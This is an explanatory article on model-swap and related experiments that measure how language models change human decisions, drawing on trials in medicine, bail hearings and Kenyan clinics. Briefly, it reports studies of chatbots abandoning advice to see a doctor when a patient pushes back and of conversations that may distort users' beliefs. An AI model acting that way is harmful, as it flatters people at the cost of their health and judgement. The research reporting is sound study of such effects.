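# Model-swap experiments: measuring how much an AI model changes the decisions made with it

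## What it means for a model to change a decision

A model-swap experiment measures how much a language model changes the decisions people make with its help. The experimenter keeps the tasks, people and surrounding software the same, replaces the model with another, and compares what people decide. Related experiments take the model away from some users, rewrite its instructions or hide its suggestions. All of these experiments study an embedded model, which is a language model that supplies text, advice or actions in a workflow whose result people or institutions rely on. The approach borrows heavily from medicine. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of all kinds of algorithmic assistance, of which 149 were medical.

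In an invented example, a foundation receives 1,000 grant applications, and its officers fund or reject each one. An embedded model summarizes every application and suggests a rating from 1 to 5. The officer is the decision-maker, and the applicant is the person the decision is about. An officer reads a lukewarm summary of a rural clinic's application, sees a suggested rating of 2, and rejects it. Did the model influence this decision?

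The officer read the summary and her decision agrees with the rating, but this doesn't show that the model changed her decision, because she might have rejected the clinic anyway. The answer depends on what the same officer would have decided about the same file under another condition. The model changed her decision if she would have funded the clinic without it, but not if she would still have rejected it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) frames the question the same way for predictive tools, comparing what happens with and without the tool for a given decision-maker on a specific case.

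### Potential outcomes

For one file, let Y(A) be the officer's decision with model A, Y(B) her decision with model B, and Y(none) her decision with no model, where 1 means "fund" and 0 means "reject". Statisticians call these potential outcomes because any of them could happen, though only one does. The effect of model A compared with no model is Y(A) − Y(none), which is 1, 0 or −1.

Suppose that for the invented clinic Y(A) = 0, Y(B) = 0 and Y(none) = 1. The clinic then lost its grant because the officer had access to a model, but swapping A for B would have changed nothing. "The influence of model A" is therefore undefined until someone names the alternative. Holland (1986) insisted in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of aspirin, whose "effect" means nothing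 until one states the dose, the duration and what the patient would take instead. They also warn about treatments that come in several versions. Model A under a new system prompt (a deployer's standing instructions to the model, usually unseen by the user) is a second version of model A, and the officer might decide differently with it.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) applies the same idea to the content of the advice. A recommendation can be positive, negative or absent, and the decision is yes or no, so each case has one of eight possible patterns of response. In two of those patterns, always yes and always no, the recommendation has no effect. For example, if an officer would fund a superb application with any recommendation or none, her pattern for that file is always yes, and a high rating has no effect on her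 decision even though it agrees with it.

Nobody ever observes a whole pattern. One cannot observe both responses of the same unit, so one cannot observe the effect on it. Holland named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Giving the officer the same file again without the model does not solve the problem, because she remembers the clinic and the summary. Holland noted that a repeat works only if the response does not depend on when one measures it and the first exposure leaves no trace. A light switch comes close to meeting both conditions. The model roughly meets them too, because an experimenter can clear its memory, unlike the officer's, and give it the same file again, although its answers may vary by chance.

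An experiment can avoid this problem by estimating the average effect over many files instead of the effect on a single file. In the invented office, a random draw sends 500 of the 1,000 files to officers working with model A and the other 500 to officers working without a model. These two conditions are the arms of the experiment. The average effect is the mean outcome under one condition minus the mean outcome under the other, over the same population of cases, or E[Y(A)] − E[Y(none)], where E means the average over all 1,000 files. If the officers fund 150 files in the first arm and 130 in the second, the estimate is 30% − 26%, or 4 percentage points.

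No file appears in both arms, so the estimate depends entirely on the random draw. Because the draw is unrelated to the quality of the files, decisions on the 500 files in the first arm show, apart from chance variation, how all 1,000 would have been decided with the model. Without the draw, the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose officers open the assistant only when a file puzzles them, and puzzling files tend to be weak. They might then fund 20% of the files they handled with the model and 36% of the rest, even if the model had changed no decisions. Holland called such a raw difference the *prima facie* causal effect. Random assignment makes it reasonable to read that difference as the average effect.

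The estimate also assumes that the condition assigned to one file does not affect the decision on another. A fixed grant budget would make that assumption doubtful, since every extra award leaves less money for the next applicant.

A model can also change many individual decisions without changing the average. Hernán and Robins describe an imaginary population of 20 people, with both potential outcomes known for each. Ten die if everyone receives a heart transplant and ten die if nobody does, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant changes the outcome for 12 of the 20, killing six who would have lived and saving six who would have died. Similarly, a foundation could find that its officers fund 28% of applications with or without the model, even though the model changes which ones they fund. Determining the share of individual decisions changed takes further measurements.

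### Output, decision and outcome

So far Y has stood for the officer's decision, but an experimenter can measure a change at three levels and has to say which. These are the model's output (the summary and the rating), the human decision (to fund or reject), and the outcome for the applicant (such as whether the clinic opens). Switching from model A to model B might produce quite different summaries without changing any decision. It might also change the decision on the clinic without changing the outcome, because the clinic finds the money elsewhere.

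Researchers often measure the outcome on someone other than the person who sees the advice. In Wang and Baiocchi's example, a physician sees an alert meant to help the patient. The alert can affect the patient only through the physician's behaviour, so if a trial shows no effect on patients, the advice may still have been good but delivered in a form the physician could not use. Accuracy on a test set cannot replace such a trial because it measures the tool alone, without the person who may ignore it, follow it selectively or misread it.

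*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, that distinguished a judge's decisions from what arrestees did afterward. The judge chose between requiring cash bail and releasing an arrestee without a deposit. In a random subset of hearings, the judge received a recommendation computed from a risk score (a fixed formula, not a language model). D(1) and D(0) are the judge's decisions with and without the recommendation, and Y(d) is what the arrestee does after decision d. This notation assumes that the recommendation affects the arrestee only through the decision. The assumption would fail if the judge mentioned the score in court and this changed how the arrestee behaved. It would also fail in the invented grant office if applicants were sent the model's summary as feedback.

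Measuring outcomes is also difficult because the decision determines which outcome can be observed, a problem the bail researchers call selective labels. A court cannot observe how a person held to cash bail would have behaved without that condition, and a foundation cannot observe what a rejected clinic would have done with the grant. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that randomising the advice still identifies the *difference* in error rates between the judge alone and the judge with advice, even though neither error rate can be known by itself.

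### Influence and benefit

Influence is any change in the decision. Benefit is a change for the better, by some standard that does not come from the model.

In the bail trial, the judge's decisions agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see it and in 75.5% when the judge did, so the recommendation had some influence. It barely changed the overall rate of cash bail, which, adding up the published counts, was 25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. Judges shown the recommendation required cash bail more often where the formula recommended it (52% of those cases against 43%) and less often where it did not (11% against 15%). The subgroups are small, so these figures are rough, but the shifts go in opposite directions and nearly cancel, as in the heart-transplant table, though they are smaller here. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement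 in how well the judge's decisions separated arrestees who would go on to miss court or offend from those who would not.

Even when a model has a larger influence on decisions, it can also be unclear whether it improves them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of five experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it in 26.8% of decisions, against 8.0% for physicians deciding unaided, and the recommendation's effect was not significantly weaker when it was poor. Physicians who saw the recommendation made optimal decisions 56.3% of the time, against 47.1% for those unaided, but this difference was not statistically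 significant (p = 0.077). The experiment does not rule out a benefit, but it gives much firmer evidence that the recommendations influenced decisions than that they improved them.

### Why logs, acceptance counts and self-reports do not measure influence

Organisations usually have evidence that is easier to get than an experiment's, but all of it describes only the condition that occurred.

Usage logs cannot show whether a model changed a decision. The invented foundation's log might record that officers opened the model's summary for 900 of the 1,000 files. Some of them had already made up their minds, and the log does not record what the others would have decided without the summary. Larger datasets have the same problem. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's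 beliefs, value judgments or actions. They mainly measured the potential for such distortion, because transcripts often do not show what users value or what they go on to do. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, the rate appeared to rise after May 2025, around the release of two new Claude models. They did not attribute the rise to the models, because the mix of users giving feedback may also have changed.

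Counting how often people accept a model's suggestions records their decisions but not what they would have decided without the model. If the invented officers accept the suggested rating on most files, they would have agreed with the model on many of those files anyway. For this reason, in Raji and Liu's model of a judge with a risk score, the judge's readiness to follow the score is only a lower bound on how often the two agree. Acceptance counts can also understate the model's effect. An officer might find a rating of 5 suspiciously generous, reread the budget because of it, and reject an application she would otherwise have funded. The foundation would count this as a refused suggestion, although the suggestion caused the rejection. Something similar seems to have happened in the sepsis experiment. When the advice was poor, physicians tended to choose treatments one step away from it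 (38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% unaided, p = 0.09), and those treatments were far more often optimal than ones further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation", and a count of accepted recommendations misses it.

Users have no more access to Y(none) than anyone else does, so asking them may not show how much a model changed their decisions. An officer at the invented foundation may be mistaken when she sincerely reports that she forms her own view of every application and treats the summary as a convenience. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate products before and after reading an AI summary of customer reviews. Some summaries were favourable and some were reworded to be unfavourable. On average, attitudes moved 0.64 points towards the summary on a five-point scale, and the effect was stronger when people read the summary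 before the reviews. Participants still ranked the reviews as more helpful, even where the summaries had moved them more. Wang and colleagues interpret this as unrecognised reliance, though a question about helpfulness doesn't directly measure influence. In interviews for *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), some participants were surprised to learn how many choices a language model had made for them without being asked.

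Self-reports of influence sometimes match the direction of the actual effect. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), advice tailored to the participant's context moved people's rankings closer to the AI's. Participants did not trust the AI more or rate its advice as better, but they reported feeling more influenced. Such answers may hint at where to look for an effect, but they do not measure its size, and a foundation would not know in advance whether its officers resembled these participants or the shoppers.

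### Ways to create the missing comparison

To learn what would have happened otherwise, someone has to change the conditions deliberately. Four interventions are available:

- Giving the model to some officers or files and withholding it from others compares Y(A) with Y(none), the effect of having the assistant at all.
- Swapping model A for model B, with the tasks, people and surrounding software unchanged, compares Y(A) with Y(B).
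- Rewriting the system prompt while keeping the model shows how much the decisions depend on whoever writes the instructions.
- Hiding, delaying or replacing a suggestion, while the model still runs in the background and the software records what it would have displayed, isolates the effect of that one piece of advice.

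## Choosing what to compare the model with

Each of these interventions compares the embedded model with a baseline, and researchers can choose from six main baselines. The right-hand column of the table shows what each would be in the invented grant office.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Invented grant office |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | What does the model add to people's unaided judgement? | Officers read the application and nothing else |
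| Whatever people normally use | What would introducing the model change in practice? | Officers search the web, ask colleagues and use the tools they already have |
| Another model | Does the choice of model matter? | Model B writes the summaries and ratings |
| An earlier version | Did an update change decisions? | Last year's version of model A writes them |
| The same model under neutral instructions | How much depends on the deployer's instructions? | Model A has only the instruction to summarise and rate |
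| The model alone | What do people add or lose? | The foundation funds every application that model A rates 4 or 5 |

Outside a laboratory, few people make decisions without any assistance. A model can therefore look very useful when compared with unaided judgement, yet add little in practice, where people would otherwise have used a search engine. Syfrah (2025), a directory of clinical trials, lists a Chinese trial with 6,360 adults enrolled that made both comparisons. Participants read a short description of an illness and guessed, without help, what was wrong and how urgently to seek care. They then looked for information with either a DeepSeek language model or a search engine, and answered again. The change between a person's two answers measures what the tool adds to unaided judgement, if a second attempt without a tool would have changed nothing. The difference between the two groups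 measures what the model adds to ordinary searching.

The investigators barred the search-engine group from using chatbots. Without such a rule, the normal-use baseline shifts as people's habits change. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they used chatbots for health questions. If a third of a control group used a chatbot, and it affected them just as the tested model affects its users, the measured difference would be only two-thirds of the difference between using a chatbot and not using one. That smaller number is the right one for a hospital deciding whether to introduce a new assistant today, but it understates how much chatbots influence health decisions.

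Comparing a model with its predecessor is useful when a supplier updates a model that people already rely on. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* compares the output of different versions. To compare the decisions people make with each version, an organisation needs continued access to the old one.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) used nearly neutral instructions as its baseline. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a symptom-checking assistant built on Google's Gemini. The baseline version's only instruction was to keep to medical and health topics, while the other four had instructions to draw more information out of the user. Those four produced lists of likely diagnoses that were on average about 28% more accurate. This comparison isolates the effect of the instructions.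 It cannot show how much any version changed people's decisions, because every group had a model and the researchers scored the model's lists instead of what users did about their symptoms.

Adding the model's own performance as a baseline can change how we interpret a trial. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems. Their accuracy was 75% with traditional resources, 82% when they gave their opinion before the model and 85% when the model went first. The model alone scored 90%, which did not differ significantly from either collaborative result. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the model helped the clinicians, but no evidence that their involvement improved on the model's own accuracy.

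### What a model swap misses

Suppose officers in the invented grant office would fund 40% of the 1,000 applications with no model, 48% with model A and 49% with model B. Replacing A with B raises the funding rate by 1 percentage point, while removing A lowers it by 8 points and removing B lowers it by 9. If the foundation ran only the swap, it might conclude that the model hardly affects how many applications get funded, even though A adds 80 grants and B adds 90.

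A swap measures the difference between two effects:

E[Y(B)] − E[Y(A)] = (E[Y(B)] − E[Y(none)]) − (E[Y(A)] − E[Y(none)]) = 9 − 8 = 1 point

Any effect on the funding rate that the two models share appears in both brackets and cancels. For example, both might write encouraging summaries that play down a weak budget.

Two models are likely to share such tendencies because their developers train them on much of the same public text and tune them by similar methods, such as rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. If raters like encouraging summaries, both models may learn to write them.

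*AI îi face pe plac pacientului*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax, describes a tendency shared by chatbots from five companies, though it does not trace the cause to training. British researchers simulated 700 conversations about sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The chatbots kept to their advice to see a doctor in all 350 conversations where the fictional patient accepted it, but in only 225 of the 350 where the patient played down the same symptoms and refused tests. Depending on the chatbot, lifestyle tips replaced the medical advice in about a quarter to a half of the conversations with the patient who refused tests. Swapping the worst chatbot for the best would show a difference of about 25 percentage points, but it would not show that even the best one dropped the advice in about a quarter of those conversations.

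Models can also differ sharply on particular kinds of case. *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), a Russian news report, covers an Israeli study that tested six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 225 clinical scenarios. Overall, 5.4% of the answers recommended an unnecessary test or treatment, but in the same disputed situations one model did so less than 10% of the time and another 80%. Many of the errors concerned ultrasound scans of small thyroid nodules, on which two American medical bodies disagree. Changing the model in the grant office might also matter most for borderline applications, and an average over all 1,000 files could hide that effect.

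Adding a no-model arm to a swap shows how much of the influence comes from having any model and how much depends on which one. The invented foundation would learn that most of the increase would remain if it changed supplier. Comparing only model A with no model could not establish this, because model A might be unusual.

One advantage of the swap is that officers need not know which model they have, which makes the 1-point difference easier to attribute to the models themselves. Officers without a model know that they lack one, and they may run short of time because they have to read every application in full. Some of the 8 points might also come from having a summary of any kind, which the foundation could test by adding an arm with summaries written by people.

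### The Oxford study of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports an Oxford-led experiment that combined a model swap with a normal-use control group and also tested the models alone. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group free to use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the controls used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually that of the National Health Service.

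Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. They chose a course of action, or "disposition", on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best disposition for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses in each of the four arms.

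When the models received the full text of a scenario without a user, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of all model users combined (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Disposition accuracy did not differ significantly between the control group and the users of any model.

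Without the control group, the experiment would have missed the main result. Users of GPT-4o named about 0.48 relevant conditions per response, users of Llama 3 about 0.45 and users of Command R+ about 0.39, taking the midpoints of the published intervals. Someone who saw only those numbers might choose GPT-4o. But the controls named about 0.61, more than the users of any model. The experiment shows that, for these scenarios, the models were worse than people's usual sources for naming conditions and no better for deciding what to do. It does not show that they were worse than no help at all, because the controls could use any source.

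Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find where information was lost. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. These rates are well below those the models achieved alone, which suggests that users often left out something the models needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information in 16 of them. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

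The models also made errors. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Even more information was lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least 65% of conversations, but users included one in only about a third of their answers. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, yet its users named the fewest. The differences between models are small enough that this reversal may be due to chance, but it illustrates why choosing a model by its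 output is risky when the aim is better decisions.

All three models date from 2024, and the researchers collected the responses between August and October of that year. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a co-author replies that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but does not name the studies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The test included no human users, so it provides a newer result only for the model-alone baseline.

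The Chinese trial comes closest to a repeat. It ran from April to July 2025 with two DeepSeek models and also tested the models alone and 33 physicians, but the listing on Syfrah gives no results. The investigators excluded model users who finished in under six minutes, but excluded search-engine users only if they finished in under three. Hurried people may therefore have been removed from one group more often than from the other. If so, random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike.

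The Oxford result may not hold for every model or user. Breda and colleagues instructed assistants to question people more thoroughly, which might reduce the problem of incomplete first messages, although their trial did not test whether users acted on the diagnoses. Trained users may also get more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Grant officers are also trained for their decisions, so the foundation should not assume they would resemble the Oxford participants.

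### Benchmarks and simulated users as substitutes

Testing a model alone is faster and cheaper than recruiting people, but the results may not predict the decisions people make with it. Bean and colleagues compared two such tests with their results from human participants. One was a set of 236 medical exam questions on the conditions in the scenarios. Scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%.

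For the other shortcut, the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient and consult each of the three models, in 300 simulated conversations. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. Nor did the simulated scores show which scenarios people found hard. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that a 10-point rise in the simulated score went with a 10-point rise in the human score. The coefficients were between 0.20 and 0.33 for dispositions, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

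Studies outside medicine have found similar faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users and found the simulated users too cooperative, which made the assistants look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the user changed an assistant's success rate by up to 9 points, nine times the difference between models A and B in the invented office.

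Simulation can work better for ranking assistants. When *SimulatorArena* (2025) gave simulated users profiles of real people's backgrounds and writing styles, those users' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements on maths tutoring and document writing. But even a correct ranking doesn't show whether any of the assistants is better than having no assistant.

Estimating that kind of difference is harder than producing realistic answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three companies' models simulate 59,508 real participants in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. The models simulated individual answers about as accurately as simple regression models did, but their estimates of the 11 interventions' average effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared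 with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. An error of that size would be as large as the whole effect of model A in the grant example. Swapping one simulator for another would not have exposed the problem, because all three had errors of about the same size.

Simulated officers would also undermine the no-model arm. A simulated officer is a language model, so a model would be making the decisions in every arm, and any tendency it shared with models A and B might not show up in the comparison. The foundation could still use simulated officers to find software faults and confusing instructions before recruiting people. Before relying on them to measure influence, it would need to show that they reproduce the *difference* between arms found in an experiment with real officers, preferably on similar applications.

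### Choosing the outcome before seeing the data

The experimenter also has to choose which outcome to compare across the arms. One option is how often officers agree with the model's suggestion. To compare agreement with and without the model, the foundation would have to record what the model would have suggested for files in the no-model arm. In a swap, agreement can stay at 80% while many decisions change, because the models make different suggestions and officers usually follow the one they see.

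The direction of the decision, such as the share of applications funded, can be measured for every file without extra work. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as in the bail trial. A panel of experienced officers could set the standard for judging the quality of grant decisions, as the doctors did in the Oxford study, as long as its members did not read the model's summaries first.

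The result for the person affected usually matters most, but measuring it can take a long time and require a very large sample. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenyan clinics, enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in each group, so the data were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

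Because these outcomes can lead to different conclusions, the experimenter should name the main one before seeing any data. In the Oxford study, model users did worse than controls at naming conditions but about equally well at choosing a disposition. If the researchers had chosen the main outcome afterward, a critic of chatbots could have reported only the result for conditions, while a supplier could have reported only the one for dispositions. Bean and colleagues registered their plan in advance and reported both. They also disclosed that they had added the tests of models alone later, and that they had changed the rule for when to stop collecting responses because of technical failures.

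The Chinese investigators submitted their registration in November 2025, more than four months after they had finished collecting data. It lists two main measures of accuracy and two secondary ones, but does not show whether they chose these before seeing the results. If a model had no effect and an experimenter tested four independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. For related outcomes, like those in this trial, the chance would generally be lower, but still more than 5%. The invented foundation could avoid the problem by recording in advance that its main outcome is the share of applications funded, and by defining which files count as borderline before any officer sees a rating.

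## Giving some decision-makers the assistant and others not

An experimenter must choose whether to randomize access to the assistant by case, by decision-maker, or by whole team or site. Randomizing by case gives the most precise estimate, but randomizing by decision-maker or site protects better against contamination, which happens when the assistant influences decisions that people are supposed to make without it.

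### Cases, people or sites

Suppose the invented foundation has 20 officers, who each decide on 50 of the 1,000 applications. The foundation could switch the model on for a random half of each officer's applications. Each officer would then decide on 25 applications with the model and 25 without it, so differences in strictness between officers would cancel out.

But an officer who has read 25 of the model's encouraging summaries may start to judge her other 25 files more favorably too. Suppose, as before, that the officers would fund 40% of applications if nobody had the model and 48% if everybody did. If reading the summaries raises their funding rate on files without the model to 43%, the experiment will show an effect of 5 points instead of 8. This is interference, in which one case's condition affects another case's outcome. Adding more files would not help, because the estimate would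 still center on 5 points.

The foundation could instead assign the model by officer, so that ten officers have it for every file and ten never have it. No officer then switches between working with and without the model, although colleagues may still pass on what they learn. An officer who has come to rely on the model might also refuse to join a trial that could take it away.

Assigning whole regional offices would prevent most of the exchange between colleagues. It also makes sense if the officers in an office share a fixed budget. But there are few offices. If the foundation has four and gives the model to two at random, the two most generous offices will end up in the same arm one time in three.

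### What it costs to randomise groups

Fifty decisions by one officer carry less information about the model than fifty decisions by fifty officers. If the one officer happens to be strict, all her decisions lean the same way, and the experimenter may mistake her strictness for an effect of the model. The design effect is the factor by which this grouping increases the variance of the estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

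Here m is the number of cases per decision-maker, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between decision-makers. Grouping loses no information if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, each decision-maker has the same outcome in all her cases, so 50 of them provide no more information than one. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would provide the same information.

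The Kenyan trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* randomised 103 clinicians and analysed 9,347 patients, or about 91 per clinician. If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. Even a correlation this small nearly halves the effective sample size, to about 4,900 independent patients. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed a smaller design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.006.

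Recruiting more clinicians helps more than adding patients per clinician. With ρ still at 0.01, doubling the patients per clinician would raise the effective sample from 4,900 to about 6,700, while doubling the number of clinicians would raise it to 9,800. If the researchers had randomised the 16 clinics instead, with about 584 patients in each and the same ρ, the design effect would have been 6.8 and the effective sample under 1,400.

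Grant officers probably differ from one another more than this, because a funding decision depends more on the officer than a patient's recovery depends on the clinician. With a ρ of 0.05, the design effect for 50 files per officer is 3.45, so the foundation's 1,000 files provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. If the foundation randomised files, and the model's advice on one file did not affect decisions on others, it would measure the 8-point effect with a margin of about 6 points either way. If it randomised officers, the margin would be about 11 points, and it could not distinguish the effect from zero. It could recover some precision by pairing officers who funded similar shares of applications last year and giving the model to one officer in each pair.

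So contamination biases the estimate, while grouping makes it less precise. As a rough rule, if a fraction c of the effect leaks into the unassisted cases, an experiment that randomizes cases needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many of them to detect the remaining effect. For a 30% leak, that is about twice as many, close to the design effect assumed for grouping in Kenya. Even with the extra cases, the experiment would underestimate the effect by 30%.

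### The trial in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu and colleagues ran the trial from April to July 2025 in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, all run by one company, Penda Health. The decision-makers were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a senior colleague to consult. The researchers assigned 52 of them to work with an assistant called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They did not randomise patients, because an officer could not realistically alternate between the two conditions without one affecting the other.

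AI Consult ran inside the electronic record system. As an officer entered notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o read them and returned advice on diagnosis and treatment, marked green for no concern, yellow for a minor concern or red for a critical one. Officers received the advice without having to ask for it and could ignore it. The control group used the same record system with the assistant switched off.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14 without knowing which arm each patient was in. Two doctors from a panel of six then independently judged each reported event.

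Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the model arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). These counts give an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with the model. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, meaning lower odds of failure with the model (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13).

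The two figures can point in opposite directions because the arms drew their patients from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the model arm but only 8.6% of the controls. The Pipeline clinic supplied 1.9% of the model arm and 13% of the controls. With about six officers per clinic, chance can easily leave most of a clinic's patients in one arm. Two invented clinics show what can follow:

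| | Failures with the model | Failures without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X, sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y, healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The model does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic removes the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic.

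The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide, but it is weak evidence of a benefit because its interval includes 1 and its direction depends on the adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so most of the estimates will tend to fall on the same side as the average.

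WEMU's radio report *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the reduction in the adjusted odds of failure. The model arm had more failures than the control arm, which a listener would not guess from the report.

### What the null result rules out

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They estimated that the assistant prevented 5 failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. A large benefit and a sizeable increase in failures are therefore both unlikely. But a reduction of a quarter remains quite possible, and could matter a great deal across a whole health system. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful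 difference.

The result also doesn't show what would happen after 14 days, or with a better model than GPT-4o. It doesn't show that the assistant left the officers' decisions unchanged, either. The panel reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated those from the model arm higher, with odds ratios of 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness. These differences are too large to be explained by chance.

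It is harder to tell how far the better notes reflect different care. The software let officers copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the better notes may contain the model's text without any change in what the officer did for the patient. Measures closer to the decision changed less. The researchers found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, though the interval was wide (odds ratio 0.48 to 1.55). An analysis they added later found that spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run. The University of Birmingham titled its press statement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because that evidence comes mostly from ratings of notes.

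An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had results in the same direction. Clinicians with access to AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and every clinician who answered a survey thought it had improved their care. That study may also have affected the later trial. If some officers in the control arm had learned from using the earlier version, the trial compared officers who had the assistant with officers who still benefited from their past use of it.

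Individual cases can also matter without noticeably changing the average. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told WEMU that a yellow alert made her listen to the heart of a baby she thought had a cold. She heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She may well be right that she would have missed it without the alert, but a few such cases would barely change a 2% failure rate.

### Offering the assistant and using it

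People who have an assistant don't always follow its advice. The panel in Kenya reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's choice to follow or disregard the advice justified in 28.4% of cases.

Like other acceptance counts, these rates don't measure influence, since an officer who hadn't finished typing might already have planned the test the alert recommended. They do suggest that good advice may have done little for patients partly because officers often followed only some of it.

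An intention-to-treat analysis ignores these differences in use and compares everyone assigned to the assistant with everyone assigned to work without it. It therefore estimates the effect of *offering* the assistant, which an organisation needs to know when deciding whether to introduce one. The effect of *using* it may be larger.

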